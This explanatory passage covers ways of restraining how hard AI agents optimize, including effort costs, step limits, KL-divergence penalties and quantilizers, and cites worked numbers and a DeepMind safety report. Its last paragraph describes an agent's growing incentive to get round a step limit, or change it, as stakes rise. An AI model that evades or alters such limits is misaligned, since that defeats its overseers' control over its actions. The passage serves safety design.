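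An effort cost prevents the agent from wasting steps on small rewards, but a step limit is also needed to stop it from taking hundreds of steps for a large one. Using both therefore works better than using either alone if the aim is to restrain effort at every level of reward.

The same contrast appears when designers restrict how far an agent may depart from its usual behaviour. Marklund and colleagues show that a restriction of the right strength can make an agent both safe and useful. Their restriction is a penalty, so the agent maximises λ times its expected reward minus the KL divergence of its way of choosing plans from a default. Suppose the default is to choose at random among 1,000 plans, where one extreme plan has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. When λ is 1, the agent chooses the extreme plan 0.3% of the time. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as raising λ to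 10, and the agent then chooses that plan 96% of the time.

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015, instead chooses at random from a fixed top share of its possible actions. If that share is 10%, it chooses the extreme plan 1% of the time, however large the reward. The main difficulty is finding a set of actions where a random choice is safe and a choice from the top few per cent still completes the task.

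Limits also reduce gains the most when the stakes are high. With slow returns and a reward of 1,000,000, an agent that loses 1 per step gains about 46,000 less if it also has to stop at 20 steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes satisficers and quantilizers as unlikely to be worthwhile, because they would plan and act less well on every task. It adds that most methods of limiting optimization are untested in the most advanced systems.

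Further steps are worth more when the reward is larger, which also gives the agent a stronger reason to get round the limit. A 21st step would add about 0.02 for a reward of 10, but about 2,165 for a reward of 1,000,000. A hard limit holds at any stakes only if the agent can't change it, which is a reason to enforce it outside the model and to count the computation of every agent and tool that the model can use.
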